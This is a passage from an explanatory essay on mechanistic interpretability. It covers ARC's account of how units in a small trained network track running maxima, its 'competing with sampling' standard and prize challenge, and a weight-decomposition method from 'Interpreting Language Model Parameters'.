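Units 2 and 4 together keep track of the largest number so far. Unit 2 holds the previous maximum, and unit 4 holds the amount, if any, by which the new number exceeds it. If the inputs are 2, 5 and 3, the pair goes from (0, 2) to (2, 3) to (5, 0). Three other units build on this pair. One holds the gap between the maximum and the latest number, and the other two compute maxima that leave out one of the recent numbers. These maxima help with the task because when the largest number is left out, the maximum of the rest is the second-largest.

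ARC extended the idea to a hand-built network with 22 units that computes all ten of these maxima and reaches 99% accuracy. But ARC couldn't match most of the trained network's units to units in the hand-built one. Most of the 11 unexplained units have dense connections, and the small errors in the approximate rules matter more as the units get more complex. ARC therefore has a plausible algorithm for the task and a good account of five units, but no estimate of the accuracy that is competitive with sampling. It would consider such an estimate a major breakthrough and has posed it as an open challenge.

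This standard arguably measures something other than understanding. ARC's *Competing with sampling* allows an explanation to be as large as the network and as incomprehensible to a person, as long as an algorithm can use it. A biologist can know what the heart does without being able to calculate a patient's chance of survival. Still, the standard exposes a weakness in looser accounts. The rules for units 2 and 4 are clear and almost certainly right, and without a stricter test we could easily assume that the other units only fill in details.

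ARC has since offered more than $150,000 in prizes for a related problem. As the blogger jamesrahenry describes it, contestants must estimate the average value of each of a network's 256 outputs from its weights, with too little computation to find it by sampling. These networks have random weights, so a winning method would still need to be tested on trained networks.

*Interpreting Language Model Parameters* splits the weights of a much larger trained model into subcomponents, each of which carries out a small part of the computation. The method favours decompositions that need only a small fraction of the subcomponents to explain the model's behaviour on any one input. For a character encoder, one could check whether the same subcomponents are active at the third and fourth letters. The reversing rule applies the same operations at both steps, whereas the copying rule has to write to a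 different place at each.
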